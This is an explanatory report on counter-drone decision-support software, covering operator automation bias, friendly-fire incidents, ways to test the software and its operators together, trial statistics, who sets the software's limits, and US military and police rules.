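### Mistakes without a recommender

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a Georgetown University study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare air-defence incidents in the Army and Navy with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. The comparison between the two services is useful because their crews failed in opposite ways. Patriot crews accepted wrong information in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues in the West Point paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this output under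 extreme stress.

The crew may have misread the system's confusing altitude display rather than distrusted the system. If a site records only that an operator overrode correct advice, its staff can't tell whether operators need a clearer display or better evidence that the system is reliable.

People also misidentify aircraft without a machine's recommendation. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members ejected safely. No one has reported that a recommender was involved.

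The statement did not specify what had fired. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the incident who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, but could not confirm it independently. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that Congressional Research Service data list all three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the type of error but not its cause.

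A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally check the other aircraft's transponder for a friendly code first and, if they get no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. It is not known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Either way, the former pilot found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. But the Kuwaitis were on edge, and people who expect an attack are more likely to think they see one. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before, and more drones were arriving.

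In another case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. According to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, the US command preliminarily found that another American aircraft had targeted it, after several drone and missile attacks on ships and US forces in the area. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* quotes a US official who told CNN that such near misses had been common there. Pilots defending ships have to fly close to drones and missiles, "so it's hard to tell what's what".

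These cases show that removing the recommender would not eliminate identification errors. They also happened during frequent drone attacks, the same conditions in which a counter-drone operator would have to spot the software's mistakes. They don't show whether people or software identify aircraft more accurately. Nobody has published the number of aircraft that pilots identified correctly in the same months, so there is no human rate to compare with Patriot's two in 11. The pilots also had some help, since a fighter has a radar and equipment that requests friendly codes.

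### What the remedies cost

The notional operator took 10 seconds to check and answer one recommendation, out of the 15 available for a fast drone. A remedy that adds more than 5 seconds is therefore no use in that case, even if it works well in a laboratory.

**Requiring a first judgement.** The operator could look at the image and record an opinion before the recommendation appears. Since the operator has to check the image anyway, this would add only the time to record the opinion, perhaps 2 seconds, for a total of 12. Asking while the software takes its own 10 seconds to identify the drone would be better still, because the camera is already pointing at it and answering would then use none of the 15 seconds. The question should be simple, such as "Is it a drone, something else, or can't you tell?", because choosing an effector without help would take far too long.

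The evidence for having people answer before they see the advice is weaker than it seems. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and many still gave up a correct answer. No group saw the advice first, so the experiments don't show whether answering first helps. In the West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which make people check the advice for themselves, and answering first is one way to do that. However, people may defend an opinion once they have recorded it, which would lead them to refuse more good advice.

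A first judgement also needs evidence that is separate from the software's. In the harder rounds of the aircraft test, the picture hid one of the three features, so even a careful participant couldn't always be sure of the answer. The Patriot crews who saw the false ballistic missile were in a worse position, because their screen repeated the radar's mistake. An operator who looks only at the recommender's track will tend to agree with the recommendation because both rely on the same data. Operators therefore need to be able to answer "can't tell", and the software should respond by recommending another look if there is time.

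A short warning that the system is uncertain, such as "identification weak", takes less than a second to read. The cadets responded to information about how well tested their adviser was, but the public did not, so operators may need training before such warnings have any effect. The warnings also have to be accurate. If the software shows high confidence on the drones it gets wrong, displaying that confidence will make matters worse.

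A longer explanation is a poor use of the operator's time. Reading twenty words takes 5 seconds, as long as checking the image, and an operator who reads instead of checking may feel well informed without having looked at the drone. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied too much on AI when the task was harder and when the explanations were more elaborate.

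Training operators on the system's failures takes no time at the moment of decision, though it takes hours beforehand. But good software rarely fails. If it is wrong once in 50 recommendations, a trainee who works through 100 realistic cases will see about two mistakes and will probably learn that checking is a waste of time. If the trainer raises the rate to one in five, the trainee will see 20 mistakes but may go on to refuse good recommendations at work. One compromise is to start with many failures, so that trainees learn what they look like, and finish close to the real rate. The exercises should also include silent failures, such as a drone that is visible on the camera but missing from the list, or a friendly-code system that has stopped working.

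The gap between cadets and the public is at best suggestive evidence that training helps, and the Army's changes after 2003 have no published measurements of their effect. Training is still worth trying on thin evidence because it adds no time to the decision, provided the site also tests its operators on good recommendations to see whether they have become too suspicious.

**Limiting the workload.** When drones are fast, one operator has time to check only one of them properly. Limiting each operator to one drone protects the quality of the check, but in an attack by five drones, the other four need additional operators. Without them, nobody checks those drones, and the outcome depends on what the system does when it gets no answer.

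Staying alert during quiet hours is a separate problem. After the Patriot losses, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence centre, asked for help keeping crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably stay alert like this and thinks it is unreasonable to expect it. Shorter watches should help, but a site should avoid changing operators during an attack, because the new one would need seconds to work out what is on the screen.

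**Checking after approval.** The 20 seconds that the interceptor drone takes to reach its target can be used to check the target again without lengthening the time before launch. If the operator approves at the last moment and the image then shows police markings, somebody can still call the interceptor back. Patriot operators could also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who hadn't done so in 2003. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

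People who have just approved a launch may be slow to look for reasons to undo it, so it would be sensible to give that job to someone else. In the Gettysburg incident, Air Force Times reports, an officer serving as battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, although someone had called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A second person who could press a stop button without explaining or asking permission could act within the interceptor's flight time. Cummings's objection to sharing such decisions still applies, because an operator who counts on someone else to stop a bad launch may check less carefully before approving it. The second person should therefore have the camera image in view and no other task during those 20 seconds.

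## Testing the software and the operator together

Nobody can tell whether any of these remedies works without trying it on real operators, and tests of the software alone won't show it. Suppose a recommender gives wrong advice 5 per cent of the time. The operator accepts 60 per cent of the wrong advice and overrides 2 per cent of the right advice. If every override of right advice is an error, the team's error rate is:

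0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.030 + 0.019 = 0.049

The software alone is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and the team in 4.9 per cent, so the operator's check barely lowers the error rate. Even the 4.9 per cent is optimistic, because it assumes that operators who reject wrong advice then choose correctly. If they pick another wrong response half the time, the team is wrong in 5.9 per cent of cases.

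Whether the operator's check is still worthwhile depends on how many points each error loses. In 1,000 recommendations, the software alone makes 50 errors. An operator approves 30 of these and adds 19 errors by refusing good advice. Suppose all the wrong advice is to fire a missile at something harmless, which lost 300 points in the earlier example, and each wrong refusal loses the 60 points that a missile would have saved. The total loss is then 15,000 points without the operator and about 10,100 with one. But if the wrong advice only means using a slightly worse effector, losing 10 points each time, the total loss is 500 points without the operator and about 1,400 with one.

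Testers have to count each kind of error separately. They also have to test each step that leads to the decision, or they won't know which step to fix.

| Layer | What testers compare | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tracks and labels with what was really in the air | Identification errors, accuracy of stated probabilities |
| Ranking | The top recommendation with the best available option | Extra expected loss, missing advice, forbidden suggestions |
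| Operator | The operator's response with the right response | Right advice accepted, wrong advice rejected, decision time |
| Whole system | The outcome of a live trial with the outcome the defenders wanted | Drones stopped, harmless objects attacked, collateral effects |

### Testing the inputs

The most detailed public method for testing inputs comes from COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project to help police forces compare counter-drone products. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published the method in 2024 as a workshop agreement, *Unmanned aircraft systems* (CWA 18150). A workshop agreement records only what a group of interested organisations accepted, and isn't an official standard.

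Testers compare the system's tracks with the record from a satellite-navigation logger on each test drone. They can't rely on the planned route because wind pushes drones off it. The logger's clock and the system's clock also have to agree. If they differ by half a second, an accurate track of a drone flying at 20 metres a second will appear to be off by 10 metres.

CEN's tracking measures separate several faults that a single accuracy score would combine. Suppose a drone is in the monitored area for 100 seconds. The system tracks it for 40 seconds, loses it for 20, and then picks it up as a new track for the last 40. Track completeness is 0.8, the longest track segment is 0.4, and track continuity, which counts the tracks that represented the drone, is 2. For a recommender, the change of track may matter more than the 20 missing seconds, because an operator's approval of an interceptor against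 track 12 may no longer apply to anything if the drone reappears as track 15.

CEN lists four measures for identification: the false alarm rate, the missed alarm rate, the probability of detection and a combined score called F1. The last two can be calculated from the first two, which are the share of alarms that were false and the share of necessary alarms that the system failed to give.

CEN's false alarm rate also depends on the mix of drones and other objects in the trial. If image software is 95 per cent accurate, about 5 per cent of its alarms will be false in a trial with 50 drones and 50 birds. In the earlier example, where only 2 of 200 contacts a day were drones, about five in six alarms were false at the same accuracy. Testers should therefore also publish the share of birds and other harmless objects that set off an alarm, so that each site can work out the false alarm rate for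 its own mix of traffic.

CEN's measures don't cover calibration, meaning whether the software's stated probabilities are accurate. Testing calibration requires many objects. If 100 objects have a score of 0.8, a count of 72 to 88 drones is consistent with good calibration, so a count of 50 would show that the scores are wrong. With only 10 objects, a count of 6 drones instead of the expected 8 could easily be due to chance.

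### Testing the ranking

Testers can judge a recommendation by its extra expected loss, which is the expected loss of the option the software ranked first minus that of the best option, given what the testers know afterwards. Suppose the software puts the chance that a drone depends on a radio link at 0.8 and recommends the jammer for 100 test drones. The people who flew the drones know that only 50 used a link. In the earlier example, the jammer's expected loss is 15 against a drone with a link and 95 against one without, while the missile's is 40 against either. Jamming all 100 gives an average loss of 55. Jamming the 50 with a link and firing missiles at the others would have given 27.5, so the extra expected loss is 27.5 points per drone.

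The correct estimate of 0.5 would have saved 15 of the 27.5 points. The software still couldn't have distinguished the drones that used a link from those that didn't, so its best choice would have been the missile every time, for an average of 40. Saving the other 12.5 points would require a better radio sensor to detect whether each drone uses a link.

This measure has two weaknesses. It needs defeat probabilities for effectors that nobody used in the trial, so testers have to measure these separately on a range. It also takes the site's own values for damage and civilian harm as given, so software can get a perfect score even if those values are badly wrong.

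Testers also need to count some failures separately, because an average can hide them. One is a gap, when the software gives no advice or gives it after the deadline. Testers can find gaps in fixed rules by trying every combination of conditions, but an optimiser or a learned model has too many possible inputs for that. Another failure is a forbidden suggestion, such as firing a gun across a road or using a jammer at an airport that has no authority to use one. Such a suggestion may have a low expected loss, so it can improve the average.

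Testers should also replay each recorded case with small random errors added to the drone's position. If the top option changes in a third of the replays, the operator will probably see it change on screen.

### Testing the operator

To measure reliance, testers show operators some advice that is right and some that is wrong, without saying which is which. They record the share of right advice the operators accept, the share of wrong advice they reject, what they do after a rejection and how long they take. The same operators should also handle similar cases without advice. If they are wrong in 4 per cent of cases on their own and 4.9 per cent with the recommender, it has made their decisions worse.

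Average decision times can hide decisions that came too late. If nine decisions take 8 seconds each and the tenth takes 20, the average is 9.2 seconds, well under a 15-second limit, but one drone in ten still gets through. Testers should report the share of decisions that missed the deadline.

Doroftei and colleagues propose several measures of this kind, drawn from the COURAGEOUS trials and bench tests. They time how long an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, get a camera onto the track, and reach a verified decision on whether the object is a threat. They also count how many tracks the display can handle before it slows down. These measures would reveal a poor display, but an operator who confirmed every alert at a glance would get excellent times, so tests also need to measure whether the decisions are correct.

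Testers need to plant wrong recommendations because the system's own errors are too rare to study. At a 5 per cent error rate, 400 recommendations contain about 20 wrong ones. If the operator accepts 12 of these, the true rate of accepting wrong advice could be between about 36 and 81 per cent. Making half the advice wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point, gives more data but may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Testers would do better to use many operators and give each only a few wrong recommendations. If 30 operators each judge 40 cases with 2 planted errors, the test includes 60 wrong recommendations at a realistic rate. The uncertainty then falls to about 12 points either way, or somewhat more because some operators are more careful than others.

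The wrong advice planted in a test should copy mistakes the software has made. Operators will easily reject a recommendation to fire a missile at an obvious bird, and a test full of such cases would make them look more careful than they are. Some of the wrong advice should be to shoot at something harmless, and some should be to ignore something dangerous. In *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task of avoiding drone collisions to study how the direction of an imperfect aid's errors affects people's trust in it and dependence on it.

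### Testing the whole system

If the inputs, the ranking, the operator and the effector each work in 95 per cent of cases and fail independently, all four work in only 81 per cent of cases. The real figure could be higher or lower. An operator may correct a bad label, but fog that confuses the camera software may also stop the operator from seeing the markings on a police drone. Only a trial of the complete system can show which effect is stronger.

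In most live runs, the drones can fly and the operator can approve or refuse the recommendation while the system logs the response but launches nothing. Runs with planted wrong advice have to work this way, and the testers should physically disconnect the effector instead of relying on a software setting. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18 after an order that was only meant to get the launchers ready. Testers can then use a smaller number of runs with real launches to check the flight times and defeat probabilities that the system uses to rank countermeasures.

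### What the scenarios must contain

If every drone in a trial is hostile, software that always recommends shooting will score well. But in most of the 823 drone incidents from around the world that CEN's agreement draws on, pilots deliberately entered restricted areas but rarely meant harm. Test flights should therefore include many drones that require only watching or a phone call.

| Scenario | What a good result looks like |
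|---|---|
| A friendly drone missing from the flight list | The software suggests calling the agencies that fly nearby, and the operator holds fire |
| An airliner or rescue helicopter in the area | No jammer or laser that could affect it |
| Birds and party balloons | Another look with a camera before any effector |
| A radar or flight-list feed stops | The screen shows what is missing, and the list does not simply look empty |
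| A type of drone that is not in the library | The label "unknown" |
| A track with no real object behind it | A check with a different kind of sensor |
| Several drones arriving together | One joint plan that the operator can review in time |
| The best effector is empty or broken | The next best option, without delay |
| Planted wrong advice | The operator refuses it and chooses something better |
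| Nothing in the air | No alert |

CEN's method already includes many of these. It calls for a falconer with live birds, an authorised drone that strays from its agreed route while still broadcasting its identity, and a period with no drone at all. Some tests may also use devices that create false drones. CEN proposes at least 20 drones at once, which would reach the limits stated by at least a quarter of the makers that publish details of their tracking. The method doesn't include broken effectors or planted advice because it ends before anyone chooses a response.

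Testers should also combine the scenarios, since accidents often involve several faults at once. On the same night, the crew of the Gettysburg had both a broken data link and a mistaken belief about which aircraft had landed. The crew might have done well in tests of each fault alone.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a recommender makes no forbidden suggestion in 300 independent trials. Its true rate of forbidden suggestions may still be about 1 per cent. If it were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be:

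0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the software and operator together failed in 1 per cent of trials, they would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A clean record over 300 trials therefore puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For other numbers of clean trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Clean trials | True rate may still be about |
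|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the software at a base made 20 recommendations a day and 1 per cent of them were forbidden, the operator would have to catch all 73 of these a year.

The shortcut is useful for reading press releases. In EIN Presswire's *JIATF 401 Validates Next-Generation Counter-Drone Technology at Yuma*, the US counter-drone task force announced that a system had "successfully completed a rigorous series of operational tests" over two days in 2026. If the tests included 60 runs and all of them succeeded, the failure rate could still be 5 per cent.

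The trials also have to be independent. If testers record 30 flights and replay each recording ten times, the 300 results provide little more evidence than the 30 flights, and the upper limit is closer to 10 per cent. The result also applies only to conditions like those of the trials, so 300 clean runs in summer sunshine are weak evidence about performance on a foggy night. If one forbidden suggestion appears in the 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Testers can't fix the fault, drop that run and claim 299 clean ones, because the corrected software hasn't been through the trials.

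### Why simulation alone is not enough

Simulation is the only practical way to run 30,000 trials, and it lets testers try things that would be dangerous with real aircraft. But its results depend on how well the simulator matches the world. CEN's simulation had no model of weather or radio emissions. Its developers wanted to simulate real products, but manufacturers keep the details of their systems secret, so the developers wrote a basic model of a generic system. That model was enough to check whether the scoring method worked, but it couldn't be used to predict how any product would perform.

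Simulations also represent some parts of a counter-drone system better than others. According to *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), simulated data work best where people understand the mechanics and can check the simulation by testing, as with missiles and aircraft. They work much less well for human decisions. A simulator can therefore probably show when an interceptor will arrive, but not why a pilot is circling a fuel depot or whether a tired operator will accept bad advice. The 60 and 2 per cent in the team's error rate can only be measured by testing people.

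Software also tends to fail in places that differ from those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in aerial photographs. If it was trained only on images from Houston, it might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Camera software trained to recognise drones against a desert sky could have the same trouble over a northern forest.

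Live trials are also limited because they are expensive, testers cannot choose the weather, and the operators know that it is a test. Because radars can interfere with each other, CEN has testers try them one after another, so competing systems may face different weather. CEN has testers log the wind, rain, light and visibility throughout so that they can allow for the difference.

Live trials and simulation are most useful together. Testers can rebuild a live trial in the simulator and check whether the software gives the same recommendations. If the recommendations match in nearly every run, the simulator is a reasonable guide to similar conditions, and testers can use it to vary the speed or number of drones. If they don't match, testers can use the differences to find which parts of the simulator to repair before anyone trusts its other results.

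### What to repeat after an update

In July 2026, soldiers from the Army's 75th Ranger Regiment assessed an interceptor drone at Fort Benning with the task force and the manufacturer's engineers. According to Biesecker (2026), in *Interview with Lt. Col. Adam Scher*, they used different scenarios and types of drone to keep upgrading the interceptor's target-recognition software. This is a good way to improve a product, but each upgrade makes earlier results weaker evidence about the version that soldiers will eventually use.

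Even an update that clearly improves the software can disappoint. Suppose a new version is wrong in 3 per cent of cases instead of 5. Operators notice that it is more reliable and now accept 80 per cent of its wrong advice instead of 60. If they still override 2 per cent of the right advice, the team's error rate is:

0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.043

The software's errors have fallen by 40 per cent, but the team's have fallen by only about 11 per cent. The team is now wrong more often than the software would be alone, though the team's errors may still do less harm. Retesting the software without the operators would not show this.

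The easiest way to retest a new version is to run it on a large library of recorded cases and have people review only the recommendations that have changed. Some of the recordings should stay hidden from the developers, who would otherwise tune the software to them without meaning to. Even if the new version makes no errors on recordings the developers have already seen, restoring the 1 per cent limit takes 300 fresh trials.

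How much more testers need to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Drone library or image software | Identification and calibration tests, including for types the old version already recognised, then the recorded cases |
| Weights, thresholds or limits | The recorded cases, the count of forbidden suggestions and a search for gaps |
| Screen layout or wording | The operator tests, even if the advice is identical |
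| New sensor or effector | All of these and a live trial |

The operator tests are also due whenever an update changes many recommendations or makes the software noticeably more or less accurate.

Even if the software stays the same, attackers may start using different drones, a new road may open beside the fence, or half the operators may move to another base. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend that commanders certify a unit's use of a decision aid frequently, if not continuously, and routinely log how the unit uses it and how well it works. They also want units to report mistakes by the software and its users to a central collection. Testers could draw on these reports to plant realistic wrong advice in their tests.

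### What published tests measure

Before COURAGEOUS, buyers had little reliable evidence of how well detection systems worked. Geert De Cubber, who works on robotics at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told Janes (2023) that manufacturers' detection figures were "worthless" because there was no standard way of testing them. CEN's agreement provides a method for testing detection, tracking and identification, which its developers tried out in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The method treats the product as a black box and converts each measure to a score between 0 and 1, which users can weight by its importance at their site.

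The agreement deliberately excludes stopping the drone. It cites a scheme from the aviation standards body EUROCAE that divides a counter-drone system's work into detecting, deciding and mitigating, where deciding includes choosing the best response. CEN's measures cover only detecting. Users give their opinions of the interface, but the method doesn't include a full usability study.

A successor project running from 2025 to 2028 aims to turn the agreement into a full standard. It will also run performance tests with the existing method, according to the Royal Military Academy's *COURAGEOUS²*. *COURAGEOUS² C-UAS standard test methodology* (2026) reports that the first year was spent mostly on procedure and that the new draft measures still had to be proven in a field trial.

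In March 2026 the Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted guidelines that require every evaluation to collect the same core performance data (Smith, 2026, *JIATF-401 Adopts Standard Testing Guidelines for Counter-Drone Tech*). It later published the full unclassified text (Department of War, *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations and Exercises*). Common data should make products easier to compare. But "performance" usually means finding and stopping drones, and a recommender can do badly even at a site where the sensors and effectors all perform well.

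The task force first applied the guidelines in 2026 at Project Flytrap 5.0, an Army-led exercise in Lithuania with British and Australian forces and more than 20 systems. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment* (2026) describes a team combining instrument readings with soldiers' feedback. The exercise also evaluated the command software that would show soldiers their options. This software was part of the programme for which the Army had picked Lattice. The department's account doesn't mention whether the software gave advice, whether any advice was right or how often soldiers followed it.

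User feedback can't replace these figures. In December 2026 the Air Force expanded a deal with Base Operations, a company whose tool analyses drone sightings across bases. The tool flags whether a sighting needs a deeper look or can be set aside, and gives reasons. The company's founder told Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, that users' first reaction is to wish they'd had it on their last deployment. This is evidence that the old spreadsheet-based method was bad. But users can't easily notice when the tool wrongly sets a sighting aside, because they never look at it again. Analysts could test for this by reopening a random sample of the sightings set aside. If they found nothing dangerous in 300 of them, the limit of about 1 per cent would apply here too.

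CSET's guidance comes closest to covering the whole team. It has commanders ask whether the system's purpose and limits are clear, whether the data support its conclusions, and what the person and the machine can and can't do "as a single system". The 4.9 per cent figure is an answer to the last question, but CSET doesn't attach a measure or a pass mark to it. The report also concerns higher-level military decisions and excludes tools that select tactical targets, so it wasn't written for a counter-drone operator with 15 seconds to decide. Its recommendation that operators involved in lethal decisions pass an examination would still work well there, and the examination could include deliberately wrong advice.

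| Source | Inputs | Quality of recommendations | Operator reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN | Measured in detail | Outside its scope | Not measured; users rate the interface |
| Doroftei and colleagues | False alarms | Not measured | Speed only |
| Department of War on Flytrap | Instrument data on performance | Not mentioned | Soldiers' feedback |
| Probasco and colleagues | Questions to ask | Questions to ask | Questions to ask, and examinations |

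So none of them measures whether a recommendation was right or whether operators were right to follow it. Research studies come closest, but the West Point experiment, which planted wrong advice, used pictures of aircraft, and the 2025 tests of changes to FAAD C2, which timed decisions to fire, were not a field trial. US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't fill the gap either because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it doesn't cover software that ranks options for a commander.

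Adding the missing measures to an exercise like Flytrap would take little extra work, because the soldiers, drones and instruments are already there. The organisers would need to log each recommendation alongside the soldier's response and, with the effectors disconnected, insert a few wrong recommendations. Doroftei and colleagues already recommend that counter-drone systems keep a synchronised record of what the system and the operator did, so that investigators can replay an incident.

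## Who sets the limits and who answers for the result

To replay an incident, investigators also need the software's settings at the time, because people make many of the decisions behind a recommendation weeks before a drone appears. These include which zones to protect, which effectors the site may use, how much collateral harm to accept and how many points each building is worth.

A small change to one setting can change the recommendation. In the single-drone example, with a 0.8 chance of a radio link, the jammer's expected loss was 31 and the missile's was 40, including 15 for collateral harm. Suppose the base empties the houses under the missile's path for an exercise, and a staff officer lowers the collateral harm value from 15 to 5. The missile's expected loss falls to 30, so it ranks first. If the families move back and nobody restores the old value, the software will keep recommending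 a missile that flies over occupied houses, and nothing on the operator's screen will look unusual.

### Who may change a setting

Public rules rarely go into this much detail. A site could divide the settings roughly as follows:

| Setting | Who sets it | When it expires or needs review |
|---|---|---|
| Protected zones and the value of each building | Base commander | When the site changes |
| Permitted effectors | Base commander, within the site's legal powers | Every shift |
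| Ceiling on collateral harm | A headquarters above the base, after asking the aviation authority and local officials | Every few months, or when people start using the ground differently |
| Defeat probabilities | The organisation that tests the effectors | After each trial |
| Approval or countdown | A headquarters above the base | Every shift |

Someone other than the base commander sets the limit on collateral harm, because the base gets most of the benefit of a looser one. Operators should be able to tighten a limit immediately, for instance when a bus stops under the line of fire, but loosening one should require a second person's approval. A limit tight enough to rule out every effector leaves the base undefended, so the software should alert the commander when this happens.

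The log should record the old value, the new one, who changed it, who approved the change, the reason and the expiry date. Before a change takes effect, the software could rerun last month's recorded tracks and show which recommendations would change. That check would have shown the staff officer that the missile would replace the jammer, and an expiry date would have restored the 15 points when the exercise ended.

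Organisations also write exceptions into their own limits. The US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in 2026 so that its chief AI officer can waive any of its requirements, including bans on particular uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult other officials and document the reasons. The same officer can also approve uses of AI. A written waiver is better than an unrecorded workaround, but when one office can both apply and lift a limit, the limit's effectiveness depends heavily on who reads the written reasons.

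### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator is supervising and can stop it.

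The air base's interceptor drone is therefore semi-autonomous with a human in the loop, even if software finds, tracks and identifies the targets, and autonomous with a human on the loop. An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of target. Approving attacks on five drones on the screen with one button would probably count as selecting them. An order to attack any unlisted quadcopter inside the fence would not count, so a system that acted on that order alone would be autonomous.

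Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds, and two of the exemptions cover much of counter-drone work. The first is for supervised systems that target "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend an installation with people in it from a time-critical or saturation attack. The second is for systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which seems to include jammers, even unsupervised ones.

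Neither exemption depends on what lies below or behind the target, so both apply equally to a gun over a desert or a suburb. The exemption for supervised defence does depend on the kind of attack. Five fast drones would qualify, but a single slow quadcopter that leaves the operator 155 seconds to act is hard to describe as time-critical. A base that uses a countdown for every drone may therefore fall outside the exemption some of the time, and the directive makes senior commanders responsible for preventing that.

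The directive still requires exempt weapons to go through realistic testing and a legal review, their operators to be trained, and their interfaces to show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Patriot battery that fired in 2003 after an order to get its launchers ready would have failed the interface requirement. Exempt weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and in 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation.

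It is less clear whether the directive covers the recommender itself. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that shows possible targets to operators, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A recommender built into a missile launcher is probably covered. Command software that links a dozen makers' equipment might not be, although it does the same work. Just Security found it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action belongs. It would make more sense to base coverage on what the software does, since an operator with 15 seconds to decide relies on the advice just as much whichever company supplied it.

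The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, due within 90 days, and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public policy. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon writes this into its contracts, a supplier could not replace the model behind a recommender without government approval.

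### Does a recommender need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.

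Article 36 doesn't define its three terms, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it covers decision aids. A recommender doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so it is hard to call it a weapon. "Means or method" is broader, and the recommender affects what the weapons are used on. In the example of the emptied houses, a review of the missile alone would have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from one number in the software. But if every tool that influences an attack needs a review, so do maps and radios, and reviewers would have too much to review.

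One workable test is to require legal review of advisory software when its advice can lead to force within seconds, with little chance for anyone to check it. A countermeasure recommender meets that test, unlike software that plans next month's patrols. Lawyers would need to review the recommender together with its effectors, settings and approval mode, and repeat the review when any of these changes substantially.

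The Pentagon's classification of a recommender now affects how much legal review it gets. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a target of completing legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the necessary information. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. A recommender that officials group with the sensors could therefore reach operators with hardly any legal scrutiny. The memorandum also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. For software that changes every few weeks, the number of repeat reviews depends heavily on who decides which changes are material.

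The memorandum does not change the rules on using counter-drone systems, but it makes refusal harder. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version dated 5 November instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The six deaths at Port Shuaiba showed that inaction does carry a risk, and a record of delays will help the Pentagon find the offices that cause them. But the public accounts mention no matching record for approvals that turn out badly. Officials who must justify every refusal but not their approvals will probably approve more systems, including some that needed another month of testing.

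### What the police may do

Until recently, most US police forces could not lawfully jam or seize a drone. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, gave state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies that power if they complete federal training and certification. The power expires at the end of 2031, according to the FCC, the US communications regulator.

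The Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124* set out the detailed rules in July 2026, and it applies on an interim basis while the government considers public comments. Officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots can qualify online. Those who stop drones need a two-week residential course run by the FBI. By 1 July the FBI's school had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Lawfare puts the number of state and local law enforcement agencies in the country at about 17,500, so roughly one in 380 had a trained officer. Most police forces therefore can't yet act on a recommendation to stop a drone and have to call another agency.

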